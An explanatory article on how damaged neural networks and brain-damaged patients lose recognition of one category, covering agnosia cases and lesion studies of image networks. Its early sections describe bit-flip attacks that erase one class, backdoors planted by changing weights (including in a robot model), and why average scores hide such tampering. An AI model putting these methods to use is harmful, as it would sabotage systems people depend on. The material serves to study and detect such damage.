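# Selective loss of recognition in damaged neural networks

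## How a capable system can fail to recognise one kind of thing

Selective recognition loss is the failure of a neural system to recognise one category of thing while most of its other abilities stay intact. The system may be a brain or an artificial neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Neurologists call the human form agnosia and find it in some patients with brain damage. In an artificial network, a faulty memory chip, a method for shrinking the model, or deliberate tampering can cause the same kind of loss by changing the stored numbers.

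A hypothetical household robot can read the label on a medicine bottle, plan a route to the kitchen, and name the kettle, the chairs and the cat, but it labels every person in the room "coat stand". It steers round people as smoothly as it steers round furniture, and a visitor who tested it on household objects would rate it highly. None of its remaining skills depends on telling people from furniture, so performing them well is no evidence that it can tell them apart. Such a failure is possible because of how an ordinary network turns an image into a label.

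### Layers, weights and labels

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, describe a deep neural network as a function that takes an input and returns a label. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values and the label comes from a fixed list of classes. The network computes the label through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights, sometimes adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Training compares the network's labels with the correct ones and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. After that the weights stay fixed, and the computer stores each one in binary digits. The networks that Hong and colleagues studied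 range from about 22,000 adjustable numbers, in a reader of handwritten digits, to 138 million, in a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

By the time an image reaches the last layer it has become a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. In a typical classifier the last layer holds one row of weights for each class. The score of class *i* for an image *x* is

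z_i = w_i · g(x),

where g(x) is the feature vector, w_i is the row of weights for that class, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The class with the highest score supplies the label. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, built an attack on this fact. Since a class's score depends only on the feature vector and on that class's own row, they altered the rows of two classes and left every other weight in the network alone.

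For example, a toy network with three features and three classes could have the weight rows (1, 3, 0) for "person", (2, 0, 0) for "coat stand" and (0, 0, 3) for "cup". The first feature might respond to upright shapes, the second to faces and the third to handles, though features in real networks seldom have such clear meanings. Changing the sign of one weight turns the row for "person" into (1, −3, 0).

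| Image | Feature vector | "Person" score | "Coat stand" score | "Cup" score | "Person" score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | (2, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| A coat stand | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A cup | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Before the change to one of its nine weights, the network labels all three images correctly. Afterwards it no longer recognises the person. It labels that image a coat stand because 4 is now the highest score in that row. The other two labels stay the same.

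Damage to an early layer usually affects every class, because all classes rely on the features computed there. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reversed the sign of a single large weight in a filter that responds to horizontal edges. The filter's output changed drastically, and the error passed into all later layers. The location of the damage therefore strongly affects whether it impairs recognition of one category or all of them.

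Object detection adds location to the task. A detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence value, and may return no box for something in plain view. Many detectors have a backbone, whose layers compute features, and one or more heads, whose layers turn those features into boxes and labels.

### Targeted and random damage

Damaging a network means changing its weights or silencing some of its units after training. Damage is random if nobody chose its location for its effect, as with an error in a faulty memory cell. Targeted damage is a change someone chose because it affects a particular ability or does the most harm.

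Security researchers often use "targeted" more narrowly. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) call an attack untargeted if it aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, and targeted if it changes the output for specific inputs, such as all images of one class, while leaving other predictions correct. In both cases the attacker first searches for the stored digits that matter, so both count as targeted damage in the wider sense, but only the second aims at selective loss.

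Damage at randomly chosen locations can do little harm or a great deal. Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly picked weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers, and for many of them even 100,000 such changes did not consistently lower accuracy. *FlipVLA* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, found that random changes to stored digits reduced the success rate on one set of tasks to zero. The results probably differ partly because some digits control a weight's sign and others its size, and a weight that suddenly becomes enormous can overwhelm the whole computation. In neither experiment did random damage single out one category. It could do so by luck if it struck the "person" row and little else, but someone who wanted that result could target the row deliberately.

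### Missed, mistaken or merged

A detector that fails to recognise people may draw no box round them. A system may also detect something in the right place but give it the wrong label, or it may no longer distinguish people from some other category.

Galil and colleagues show the first two of these on the same photograph of a dog. After a single sign change in its backbone, the detector Mask R-CNN still traced the dog's outline accurately but gave it the wrong class. Another detector, YOLOv8-seg, no longer found the dog after one change, and drew a box labelled "bird" on its tail. The same attack had ruined both detectors in general (Mask R-CNN's score for boxes fell from 0.40 to 0.01), so the pictures illustrate forms of failure but not selective loss.

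Merging is harder to detect from the labels alone, because the network can give the same wrong label whether or not the feature vectors have merged. The toy network labelled the person a coat stand, but the two feature vectors, (2, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0), remained as different as before, and a new row of weights for "person" would restore the correct label. Suppose instead that damage in an earlier layer sets the second feature to zero for every image. The person's vector is then (2, 0, 0) and the coat stand's is (3, 0, 0). They differ only in the strength of one feature, which varies from photograph to photograph anyway. The vectors no longer contain the information needed to reliably separate people from coat stands, so no choice of weights in the last layer can do it.

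These differences affect what a tester can find. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for analysing object detectors, sorts errors into six types, including a correctly placed box with the wrong class and an object the detector missed altogether. The scoring procedure matches each real object with at most one box of the same class. A person whose box is labelled "chair" therefore counts as two errors, a missing person and a false chair, whereas a person without a box counts only as missing. To measure how much an error type affects the score, *TIDE* artificially corrects all errors of that type and recomputes it. Applied to the "person" class alone, the same procedure would show whether the detector had stopped detecting people or was giving them other labels.

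Some methods cannot register a vanished object. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a detector's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its boxes is to be wrong. An object that the detector missed has no box, and so no internal representation to examine, so the study counts misses separately. A monitor built this way could flag a person labelled "chair" but not a person who got no box. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that in most false detections the algorithm had correctly registered the presence of an object but had misplaced or mislabelled it. This finding also covers only objects that got a box, so it gives no reassurance about those that did not. The same work notes that the mix of error types varies greatly between categories, which is a reason not to infer how a detector handles "person"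 from how it handles other categories.

How much each outcome matters depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct the position of a box by hand but needs to know that the tumour exists, with robotic grasping, where even a slight position error can spoil the grip. A moving robot that labels a person "coat stand" has still detected an obstacle, but it may not detect one if it draws no box around the person.

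### Damage, misleading inputs and triggers

A network can also mislabel a person when its weights are intact. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a human eye to notice, so that the network gives it a wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. The error arises when a particular network processes a particular altered image, and the same network still labels the original correctly.

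A backdoor is a response that someone has planted in a network, and a trigger is the pattern that sets it off. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) gives the example of a network that assigns images with reflections to a class the attacker chose but classifies ordinary images normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding examples with the trigger to the training data.

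Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, group these attacks by stage: backdoors enter during training, weight changes happen after deployment, and adversarial examples arrive when the model is in use. These categories are useful but overlap. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports that very small changes to the weights of an already trained network can plant a backdoor. *FlipVLA* plants one by changing only stored digits. In one of its tests, the altered robot model still succeeded in 98% of tasks on ordinary inputs. Across eight combinations of model and task set, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The damage to such a network is in its weights, but its failure depends on a particular input, so it is better to describe what was changed separately from when the failure appears.

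In practice, testing a network on ordinary, unaltered photographs of people can distinguish these cases. A network that has lost the category fails on nearly all of them. A network that is only vulnerable to adversarial examples passes, as does one with a backdoor, unless the trigger appears in the picture. Testing each category on ordinary images is therefore a good way to find selective recognition loss, but it is unlikely to reveal a trigger.

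### Why the loss barely moves an average score

Developers often summarise a classifier by its overall accuracy, the share of all test items that it classifies correctly. Class accuracy is the same share within one category. If a test contains K classes with equally many images each, overall accuracy is the plain mean of the K class accuracies. Let one class fall from accuracy *a* to zero and let the others stay where they were. Overall accuracy then falls by

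a / K.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 80% of the images in each class, then stops recognising people, one of its classes. With 10 classes of equal size, its overall accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, which is easy to notice. With 1,000 classes, it falls by 0.08 points. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, according to Hong and colleagues, or 50 per class if the classes are equal in size, so the loss adds 40 wrong answers. Testing on a fresh sample of 50,000 images would by chance alone shift an accuracy of 80% by about 0.18 points (one standard error), more than twice the effect of losing the class. The fall can be even smaller, because the network may now correctly label images it used to mistake for people.

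Thresholds suited to studying general damage miss the loss of a single class. Hong and colleagues count a weight as vulnerable if changing one of its digits lowers accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. If all 1,000 classes start out equally accurate, a network could lose 100 of them without exceeding that limit. The threshold suited their study, which looked for severe overall harm and also recorded accuracy class by class. Bai and colleagues made an ImageNet classifier mislabel one chosen image while lowering accuracy on the remaining images by 0.09%, about as much as losing an entire class would. They present this small drop as a sign of the attack's stealth.

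For detectors, the calculation uses average precision, as described by Bolya and colleagues. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the real object enough. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence and, at each cut-off, computes precision (the share of boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The headline score is the mean average precision over all classes and, for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, also over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

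*Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 categories, and its first release included object outlines for 80 of them. Suppose a detector scored on 80 classes has an average precision of 55 for "person", and that this falls to zero while the other classes' scores stay the same. The mean drops by 55/80, or about 0.7 points. If the detector now labels people as chairs, and these errors lower the score for "chair" from 40 to zero as well, the mean drops by another half point.

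A score averaged over classes gives "person" the same weight as any other class, however common people are in the images. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) reports that "person" is the largest class in COCO, with nearly 800,000 labelled instances, and that the smallest, the hair dryer, has about 600. The survey's average of 27,000 instances per category implies that people make up roughly a third of all labelled objects. A score that pooled all objects would make the loss of "person" obvious, but it would give hair dryers a weight of about one in four thousand, so their loss would go unnoticed.

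Finding a loss that the overall score hides takes almost no extra work if the test includes the affected category. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that testers compute average precision for each class before taking the mean, so they already have the figure that would reveal the loss of "person". They still have to publish that figure, and readers have to check it.

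## Patients who lose one kind of recognition after brain damage

Neurologists test recognition one category at a time, because a patient who sees, speaks and reasons well may still fail to recognise faces or everyday objects. They call this failure visual agnosia if problems with eyesight, language, memory or intellect cannot explain it. The failure is confined to sight, so a patient who cannot name keys in a photograph may name them at once on hearing them jingle. Konen, Behrmann and colleagues (2011), in *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Object Agnosia*, distinguish object agnosia from a loss of knowledge because the patient still recognises the same objects by touch and sound.

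### Where recognition breaks down

Agnosia has two classical forms. In apperceptive agnosia, the patient cannot combine edges, brightness and colour into a whole form, and so cannot copy a simple figure or match it with an identical one. In associative agnosia, the patient can copy and match figures, and can describe objects from touch or from their names, but can no longer tell what an object is by looking at it. Apperceptive agnosia roughly corresponds to the toy network's merged feature vectors, and associative agnosia to its wrong label on intact vectors.

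Prosopagnosia is an inability to recognise familiar faces. Joachim Bodamer, a German neurologist, coined the term in 1947. One of his patients, a 24-year-old with a bullet wound to the head, no longer recognised his friends, his family or his own face, though he could still identify people by other cues, such as how they walked. *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia* (Barton, Duchaine and Albonico, 2024) defines the condition as a loss of familiarity for faces the person has seen before, which broader defects of vision or memory do not explain. Someone with prosopagnosia knows that a face is a face but cannot tell whose it is, a narrower failure than that of a robot that mistakes people for furniture. The acquired form follows brain damage, while the developmental form is lifelong and occurs without any known injury.

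Acquired prosopagnosia is so rare that Barton and colleagues needed about 25 years to study 23 patients, whose injuries came from strokes, encephalitis, tumours, surgery and, in one case, a gunshot. They measured how well each patient saw differences in the shape of faces, and asked questions about celebrities' faces that the patient had to answer from memory. Patients with damage confined to the occipitotemporal region, towards the back and underside of the brain, saw facial shape poorly but could imagine famous faces with little or no difficulty. This pattern is called apperceptive. Two patients with damage further forward, in the anterior temporal lobes, perceived faces almost normally but did very badly at imagining them. Barton and colleagues call this pattern amnestic, since the stored memories of faces seem to have gone. Some patients with damage only to the right anterior temporal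 lobe did fairly well on both tasks but still could not recognise people. They came closest to the associative form, in which perception and memory survive but are no longer connected.

A diagnosis of agnosia also requires evidence of what the patient can still do. Tests of acuity, visual field and colour vision check the patient's sight. If the patient can define an object on hearing its name, language and knowledge of that object are intact. Barton and colleagues gave the 13 patients in the later of their two groups additional tests of attention, memory and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's behaviour). They also tested whether these patients could rotate shapes in their heads and judge directions on a road map, and all of them scored in the normal range.

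However, 14 of the 23 patients had also lost part of their visual field, and some had trouble with colours or objects as well as faces. Strokes and infections rarely damage only the parts of the brain that support a single ability, so a perfectly selective loss is unusual.

### Four patients

The best-known case is Dr P., whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Dr P. did not recognise his wife by her face, although he knew her voice. In family photographs he relied on conspicuous features, identifying his brother by his square jaw and big teeth. Visual agnosia describes his condition better than prosopagnosia, the label writers often use, because he also had trouble recognising objects. Sacks told the case as a clinical story, without the standard scores and comparison groups of later studies, so it is useful mainly as an illustration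 of the condition.

Patient DF suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, when she was 34. It severely damaged the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, on both sides of her brain. She can tell colours and patterns apart, but performs at chance when telling apart two shapes that share the same colour and pattern. She identifies 67% of greyscale and colour images but only 10% of line drawings, which show only shape. She cannot copy a drawing, though she can draw familiar objects from memory.

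DF can use an object's shape and angle to guide her hand much better than she can report them. In one experiment, researchers showed her a slot set at different angles. When they asked her to report its direction, she did no better than chance, but when they asked her to put a card through it, she turned the card correctly almost as often as healthy people did. She also opens her fingers to the right width as she reaches for a block, but cannot show that width with her fingers when she is not picking the block up. Supporters of the two-streams theory explain this by saying that a ventral pathway in the brain recognises objects, while a dorsal pathway, largely spared in DF, guides movement. Critics have questioned some of the results because DF touches the block at the end of each reach and may use that contact to correct her grip. Whichever explanation is right, DF can handle an object skilfully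 without being able to say what it is, and an observer who saw only her movements would have no reason to suspect agnosia.

Konen and colleagues studied a man with much smaller damage, SM, who was 36 and had injured his head in a car accident at 18. His lesion measures 990 cubic millimetres and lies in the right fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. His colour vision and basic visual abilities are normal. With unlimited time to look, he named 76% of simple objects and 70% of line drawings, while healthy people named all of them. These scores show that even an agnosia described as "profound" can be partial. When he fails to recognise an object but then hears its name, he can define it in detail. He also has trouble recognising faces (prosopagnosia), so his injury did not affect only one category.

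The researchers used a brain scanner to measure how the tissue around SM's lesion responded to pictures. They divided the tissue into a grid of small blocks and compared SM with five healthy people. In the right hemisphere, 64% of SM's blocks responded to pictures of objects, which was not reliably lower than the 79% in the healthy group. But only 11% responded more to intact objects than to scrambled ones, compared with 66% in the healthy group. The researchers then compared the response to one object shown 16 times in a row with the response to 16 different objects. Tissue that distinguishes between objects should respond less to the repeated object. In SM, 13% of the blocks did, compared with 68% in the healthy group.

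The left hemisphere did no better, although the scans showed no structural damage to this region there. Only 4% of its blocks distinguished between objects, against 70% in healthy people. Konen and colleagues suggest that the damaged right side inhibits the left. If so, the size of a lesion is a poor guide to how much of the system it disables, as with damage to an early layer of a network. However, early scans also indicated bruising elsewhere in SM's right temporal lobe and torn fibres between the hemispheres, which makes it hard to attribute all of these effects to a lesion of one cubic centimetre.

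C.K., whom Moscovitch and colleagues described in 1997, lost the ability to recognize objects but could still recognize faces. A car hit him in 1988 while he was jogging, and later scans showed thinning of both occipital lobes. He lost the left half of his visual field but kept normal acuity and intelligence, completed a master's degree in history and became a manager in a large company. He called an abacus "skewers on a kebab" and mistook a dart for a feather duster and a protractor for a cockpit. Yet he could draw an accurate map of England from memory. When an examiner asked him to imagine a letter B lying on its side above a triangle, and then to remove the line in the middle, he correctly answered that the result was a heart.

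One patient was diagnosed with associative agnosia, though the diagnosis fits him imperfectly. He could say whether an animal in a picture had raised ears and a long tail, but he could not put the parts together into a whole, which sounds more like a failure to perceive form. He had no such difficulty with faces, and identified upright photographs of famous people as well as healthy participants did.

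### Living things and artefacts

Some patients have far more trouble recognising living things than artefacts. Warrington and Shallice (1984) proposed that people tell animals apart mainly by how they look, and tools mainly by what they are for, so damage to stored visual knowledge would harm the recognition of animals most. Seijdel, Scholte and de Haan (2021), in *Visual features drive the category-specific impairments on categorization tasks*, describe this as the dominant theory. Warrington and McCarthy revised it in 1987 to include knowledge of movement, because some patients do worse with things they would handle, such as kitchen utensils, than with large artefacts such as vehicles.

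Other researchers propose that evolution produced separate brain systems for animals, plants and artefacts, and that damage can affect one of them. A simpler explanation is that many living things look alike. Telling one kind of tree from another requires finer analysis than telling a chair from a bus, so any general loss of visual precision would impair recognition of living things first, and could be mistaken for a loss specific to that category.

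Seijdel and colleagues tested these explanations on MS, a former police cadet who contracted herpes encephalitis in 1970. The infection destroyed most of the underside of both temporal lobes. He has severe agnosia for objects and faces and no colour vision, but he reads accurately. When asked in earlier studies to list as many members of a category as he could, he did better than healthy people with non-living categories and much worse with living ones. This difference persisted for more than 40 years.

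In the new experiments, MS sorted 160 photographs of scenes into natural and manmade, and 80 photographs of objects into animate and inanimate. The animals were dogs, cats, butterflies and flies; the artefacts were cars, buses, cabinets and chairs. He was significantly better with artefacts than with animals, as his history would predict, but significantly better with natural scenes than with manmade ones. If his brain damage had removed the category of natural things, he should have done worse on natural images in both tests. The researchers conclude that visual features explain his errors better than category membership does, and they found the same reversal in an image network after removing its last block of layers.

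The reversal is good evidence against a simple loss of everything natural, but weaker evidence against a loss of living things. Beaches and mountains are natural but not alive, and colour or texture may be enough to sort them correctly. The experimenters acknowledge that they did not match the images for complexity, viewpoint or how typical each item was of its category. MS's errors with animals were also mainly with insects, which could mean that he has trouble with spiky shapes, or that he does not think of a fly when asked for something animate.

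Researchers had earlier found that showing MS the name of a related category first helped him identify living things as much as non-living things. But he still had severe problems when they asked him directly about living things. Seijdel and colleagues suggest that he retains some of his knowledge of living things but cannot reach it deliberately.

### What a double dissociation is held to prove

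In a dissociation, a patient loses one ability but keeps another. This alone is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different processes, because the lost ability may be harder. Faces resemble one another closely, so mild damage to a general recognition system might impair recognition of faces but not of cups and chairs.

A double dissociation is a pair of cases with opposite patterns, such as a patient who has lost faces and kept objects, and C.K., who has lost objects and kept faces. The argument from such a pair is easiest to see if one assumes, for contradiction, that both abilities draw on a single capacity. Let *r* be the amount of it that remains after the damage. Suppose that recognising objects requires at least *o* and recognising faces at least *f*. A patient who has lost only faces has

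o ≤ r < f,

which is possible if faces are harder. A patient who has lost only objects has

f ≤ r < o,

which is possible only if objects are harder. Both cannot be true of the same two tests, so the assumption of a single capacity fails, at least if the thresholds are similar in different people. Something that faces need must differ from something that objects need.

The double dissociation is compatible with two accounts. Many researchers have concluded that the brain contains a system dedicated to faces. C.K.'s results with upside-down photographs suggest another possibility. He was much worse than healthy people at recognising famous faces when they were inverted, although an inverted face is still a face. People seem to recognise an upright face as a whole and an inverted one part by part, and C.K. has difficulty assembling parts. Patients with prosopagnosia, by contrast, can do well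 with inverted faces. C.K. and these patients may therefore differ in how they can process an image, and this may explain why he has trouble with objects and they have trouble with faces.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as having kept an ability. They often call a score abnormal if it is more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, point out that someone could score 2.01 standard deviations below average with faces and 1.99 below with objects, and so count as having a dissociation though the difference is trivial. They adopt a stricter rule from John Crawford and colleagues, which requires that the score on the impaired task be abnormal and that the gap between the person's two scores also be abnormally large compared with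 healthy people's. They add that speed matters as well as accuracy, since a person may reach a normal score by an unusually slow method.

### Whether face and object deficits go together

Gerlach and colleagues applied this rule to 10 people with developmental prosopagnosia and 20 healthy participants. They measured face recognition mainly with the Cambridge Face Memory Test. Participants study six faces and then pick them out from groups of three, first in the same photographs and later from new angles or with visual noise. The maximum score is 72, and guessing yields 24. The healthy group averaged 59, and those with prosopagnosia scored between 30 and 43.

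The researchers tested object recognition by showing participants drawings of real and impossible objects, such as an animal that is half wolf and half donkey, and asking which were real. The prosopagnosic group performed normally with ordinary line drawings, and this result alone would have suggested that their object recognition was intact. But they did worse than the healthy group with black silhouettes and on a version of the face memory test that used cars. None of the ten showed a clear dissociation between face and object recognition. Those who recognised faces worst also tended to do worst with silhouettes, which suggested that one underlying problem affected both.

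Eight years later, two of the three researchers gave the same tests to 21 other people with developmental prosopagnosia and 21 matched healthy participants, but failed to replicate their finding (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024, *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*).

| Measure | The ten people tested in 2016 | The 21 people tested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for cars | Worse than healthy participants (median 42 against 51) | No significant difference |
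| Telling real from impossible objects in silhouette | Worse (median 0.88 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect) | No significant difference |
| Matching pictures of houses | Worse | No significant difference |
| Correlation between face memory and silhouette scores | 0.87 | −0.06 |

Some measures in the 2016 column come from only eight or nine people because not everyone took every test. In the new group, the gap between face memory and each of the two object tests was much larger than in healthy people, so the group meets the stricter rule. Gerlach and Starrfelt call this a classical dissociation, in which one ability is abnormal and the other normal. In a strong dissociation, both are abnormal, but one is much more so.

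The study also tested whether visual similarity could explain the deficit. Participants saw two faces or two houses together and judged whether they were identical. The pairs differed in one to four details, such as the shape of a nose or the spacing of the eyes, so the researchers could make the faces more alike than the houses or the houses more alike than the faces. In the earlier group, the difference in performance between faces and houses seemed to depend on how similar the pictures were. The new group was as accurate as the healthy participants at every level of similarity, even with faces, and was slower only when the faces differed in the spacing of their features, so similarity does not explain their failure on the memory test. They seem unable to recognise a face once it has left the screen, so a test that kept both faces in view would have missed most of the problem.

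The larger sample makes a selective face deficit more credible, but it does not show that the earlier result was a mistake. The researchers think that developmental prosopagnosia has several causes, some affecting only faces and others affecting objects too. The first group also did worse on the face memory test than the second, so differences in severity may explain part of the discrepancy. The findings do not settle how the adult brain responds to injury, because none of the participants had known brain damage, and a brain that never learned to recognise faces may differ from one that lost the ability.

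### Whether patients notice

Neurologists call a patient's unawareness of their own deficit anosognosia. Many people with developmental prosopagnosia do not discover that they have it until well into adulthood, and Sacks did not know that he had it for much of his life. They have never experienced normal face recognition, so they have nothing to compare theirs with. They also learn to rely on voices, hair, clothes and gait, which work often enough to hide the problem.

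Someone who loses face recognition in an accident remembers having it, and is probably more likely to notice the deficit than someone who never had the ability. These studies cannot establish how often people notice, because people who do not know that they have a deficit are unlikely to volunteer. Barton and colleagues recruited their later group partly through a website about face blindness, and the ten people in the study by Gerlach and colleagues had contacted the researchers after hearing about the condition in the Danish media.

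Even people who notice their difficulty with faces may misjudge how severe it is. The ten Danish participants also rated their everyday difficulties with faces in a questionnaire. In their published scores, reported difficulty correlates with performance on the face memory test at only about −0.3, where perfect agreement would be −1. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and was chosen for poor results on both measures. Similarly, Gerlach and Starrfelt found that their earlier group remembered faces worse than their later group but did not report more difficulty.

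Self-report can also reveal a deficit that a test misses. Brad Duchaine and Ken Nakayama gave the Benton Facial Recognition Test, a long-established clinical test, to 11 people who said they had prosopagnosia, and their average score fell within the normal range. The person taking the test sees a target face together with six others and picks those that match it. Because the target stays in view, they can compare noses, mouths and eyebrows one at a time and answer correctly without recognising anyone.

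## Silencing the face, body, scene and word units of an image network

Psychologists were damaging artificial networks to explain patients' symptoms long before networks could sort photographs into a thousand classes. Farah and McClelland (1991) used one in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* to test Warrington and Shallice's proposal that people know living things mainly by their looks and artefacts mainly by their uses. One of the patients they discuss identified 6% of pictured living things but 90% of non-living ones. Damage to the network produced much the same pattern, even though the network didn't keep its knowledge of living things in one place. The patient's scores therefore don't establish that the brain keeps that knowledge in one place.

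### A category deficit without a category module

To estimate how much visual and functional knowledge their model should include in each concept, Farah and McClelland gave 42 students dictionary definitions of living and non-living things. Half the students underlined every description of a thing's appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what it does or is for. Definitions of living things contained an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Definitions of non-living things contained an average of 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. This supports only half of the proposal, since even the definitions of non-living things contained more visual descriptions than functional ones.

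The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 represented visual knowledge and 20 represented functional knowledge, roughly the overall ratio in the definitions. Random patterns of +1 and −1 across the units represented ten living and ten non-living things. On average, a living thing's pattern included 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a non-living thing's included 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Training adjusted the weights until each picture produced the right name and each name produced the right picture. Farah and McClelland then destroyed a share of either the visual or the functional units, chosen at random, and counted how often the network still matched names and pictures correctly.

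| Share of the group destroyed | Visual units: living things correct | Visual units: non-living things correct | Functional units: living things correct | Functional units: non-living things correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

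With nearly all its visual units gone, the network did no better on living things than guessing among the 20 things, which would give 5%, but it still got 73% of non-living things right. Damage to the functional units impaired recognition of non-living things only. Together, the two lesions reproduce the double dissociation that neurologists had found in patients. Four variants of the network showed the same pattern, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

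By a rough calculation, this is because a living thing keeps only 29% of its pattern after the loss of 80% of the visual units (about 3.2 of its 16.1 visual units and all of its 2.1 functional ones), while a non-living thing keeps 53%. The table also shows that the deficit appears late. At 20% damage, the network performed equally well on both categories because training had spread each association over many weights, and a tester would have found nothing wrong.

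The model also explains a finding that was a problem for Warrington and Shallice's proposal. Patients who have trouble with living things often do badly on non-visual facts about them too. One identified only 58% of animals from descriptions that left out their appearance, although healthy people found these descriptions easy. A patient who had lost only visual knowledge should still know facts such as which animal gives milk. In the network, damage to the visual units also disturbed the activations of the intact functional units, and more so for living things. Each unit needs input from the others to reach and hold its proper value, so when a pattern loses most of its units, the remaining ones can't hold their values. Farah and McClelland call this a "critical mass" effect. Someone who tested only the network's answers would find both kinds of knowledge about animals impaired, and might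 well conclude that it had lost a store of knowledge about animals.

The model shows that such a conclusion can be wrong, but not that the brain works in the same way. Its central result follows from ratios that the researchers set by hand, and because the patterns were random, two animals were no more alike than an animal and a chair. The model does have separate parts, a visual group and a functional group, but they do not match the categories on the test. C.K.'s trouble with upside-down faces suggests that the same may be true of patients.

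Later modellers extended the idea to widespread, patchy damage. *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* notes that some people with Alzheimer's disease, which causes this kind of damage, also have category deficits. It presents a network in which either local or widespread damage can produce them.

### Finding the units that prefer one category

Farah and McClelland decided in advance what each unit stood for. In a network that learns from photographs, training determines what the units respond to, and researchers have to find out afterwards. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) examined the units of AlexNet in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the whole image) followed by fully connected layers. They trained it on the 1.2 million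 ImageNet photographs without using the labels.

A network can learn without labels if the training objective concerns the images alone. Prince and colleagues used an objective called Barlow Twins. The computer makes two distorted versions of every photograph in a batch and feeds them through identical copies of the network, each of which turns an image into a list of numbers. Let C_ij be the correlation, across the batch, between number *i* for one set of versions and number *j* for the other. Training adjusts the weights to bring these correlations as close as possible to

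C_ii = 1, and C_ij = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

When C_ii is 1, the distortion doesn't affect number *i*, so that number must reflect something about the photograph itself. When the other correlations are 0, no two numbers duplicate each other, so the whole list can be used to tell many photographs apart. The objective doesn't refer to faces or any other category.

Prince and colleagues found category-selective units with a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists locate the brain's face areas by scanning people while they look at pictures of faces and other things, then finding the tissue that responds more to faces. The researchers showed the network one of these picture sets, which had 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled images. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five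 kinds of picture, in separate statistical tests corrected for multiple comparisons. They used the same rule to define body, scene and word units, so no unit could belong to two groups.

In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. Selective units were rarer in the early layers, and their preferences were weaker. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* raised the possibility that some of this selectivity might arise without learning, so the researchers repeated the search in an AlexNet with random weights. In that network, 14.6% of fc6 units passed the test, but their preferences were much weaker and disappeared with a second set of 400 colour pictures. The trained network's preferences persisted. A unit may therefore pass the test with one set of pictures only by chance, and testing with a second set is an easy safeguard.

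### Setting the units to zero

Silencing a unit means setting its activation to zero for every image, without changing the weights. In the toy network, silencing the face feature lowers the person's score for "person" from 8 to 2, below the score of 4 for "coat stand".

Prince and colleagues trained their network without labels, so it could not classify images. They then added a final layer with one row of weights for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained only that layer, in ten passes over the photographs. A penalty on large weights left 85.4% of them close to zero, so each class depended on a small share of the features. The penalty reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the lesion results also held without it.

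The researchers scored the network by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. The intact network averaged 61.5% across the 1,000 classes. They then silenced every face-selective unit in the network, measured the accuracy for each class again, and did the same separately for the body, scene and word units. Each lesion produced a harm profile, which lists the change in accuracy for each class.

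If two lesions harmed the same classes in the same proportions, their profiles would have a correlation of 1. The correlation between the face and scene profiles was −0.21, and between the face and word profiles −0.08. The average over all pairs was 0.02. Knowing which classes one lesion harmed therefore barely helps predict which classes another would harm.

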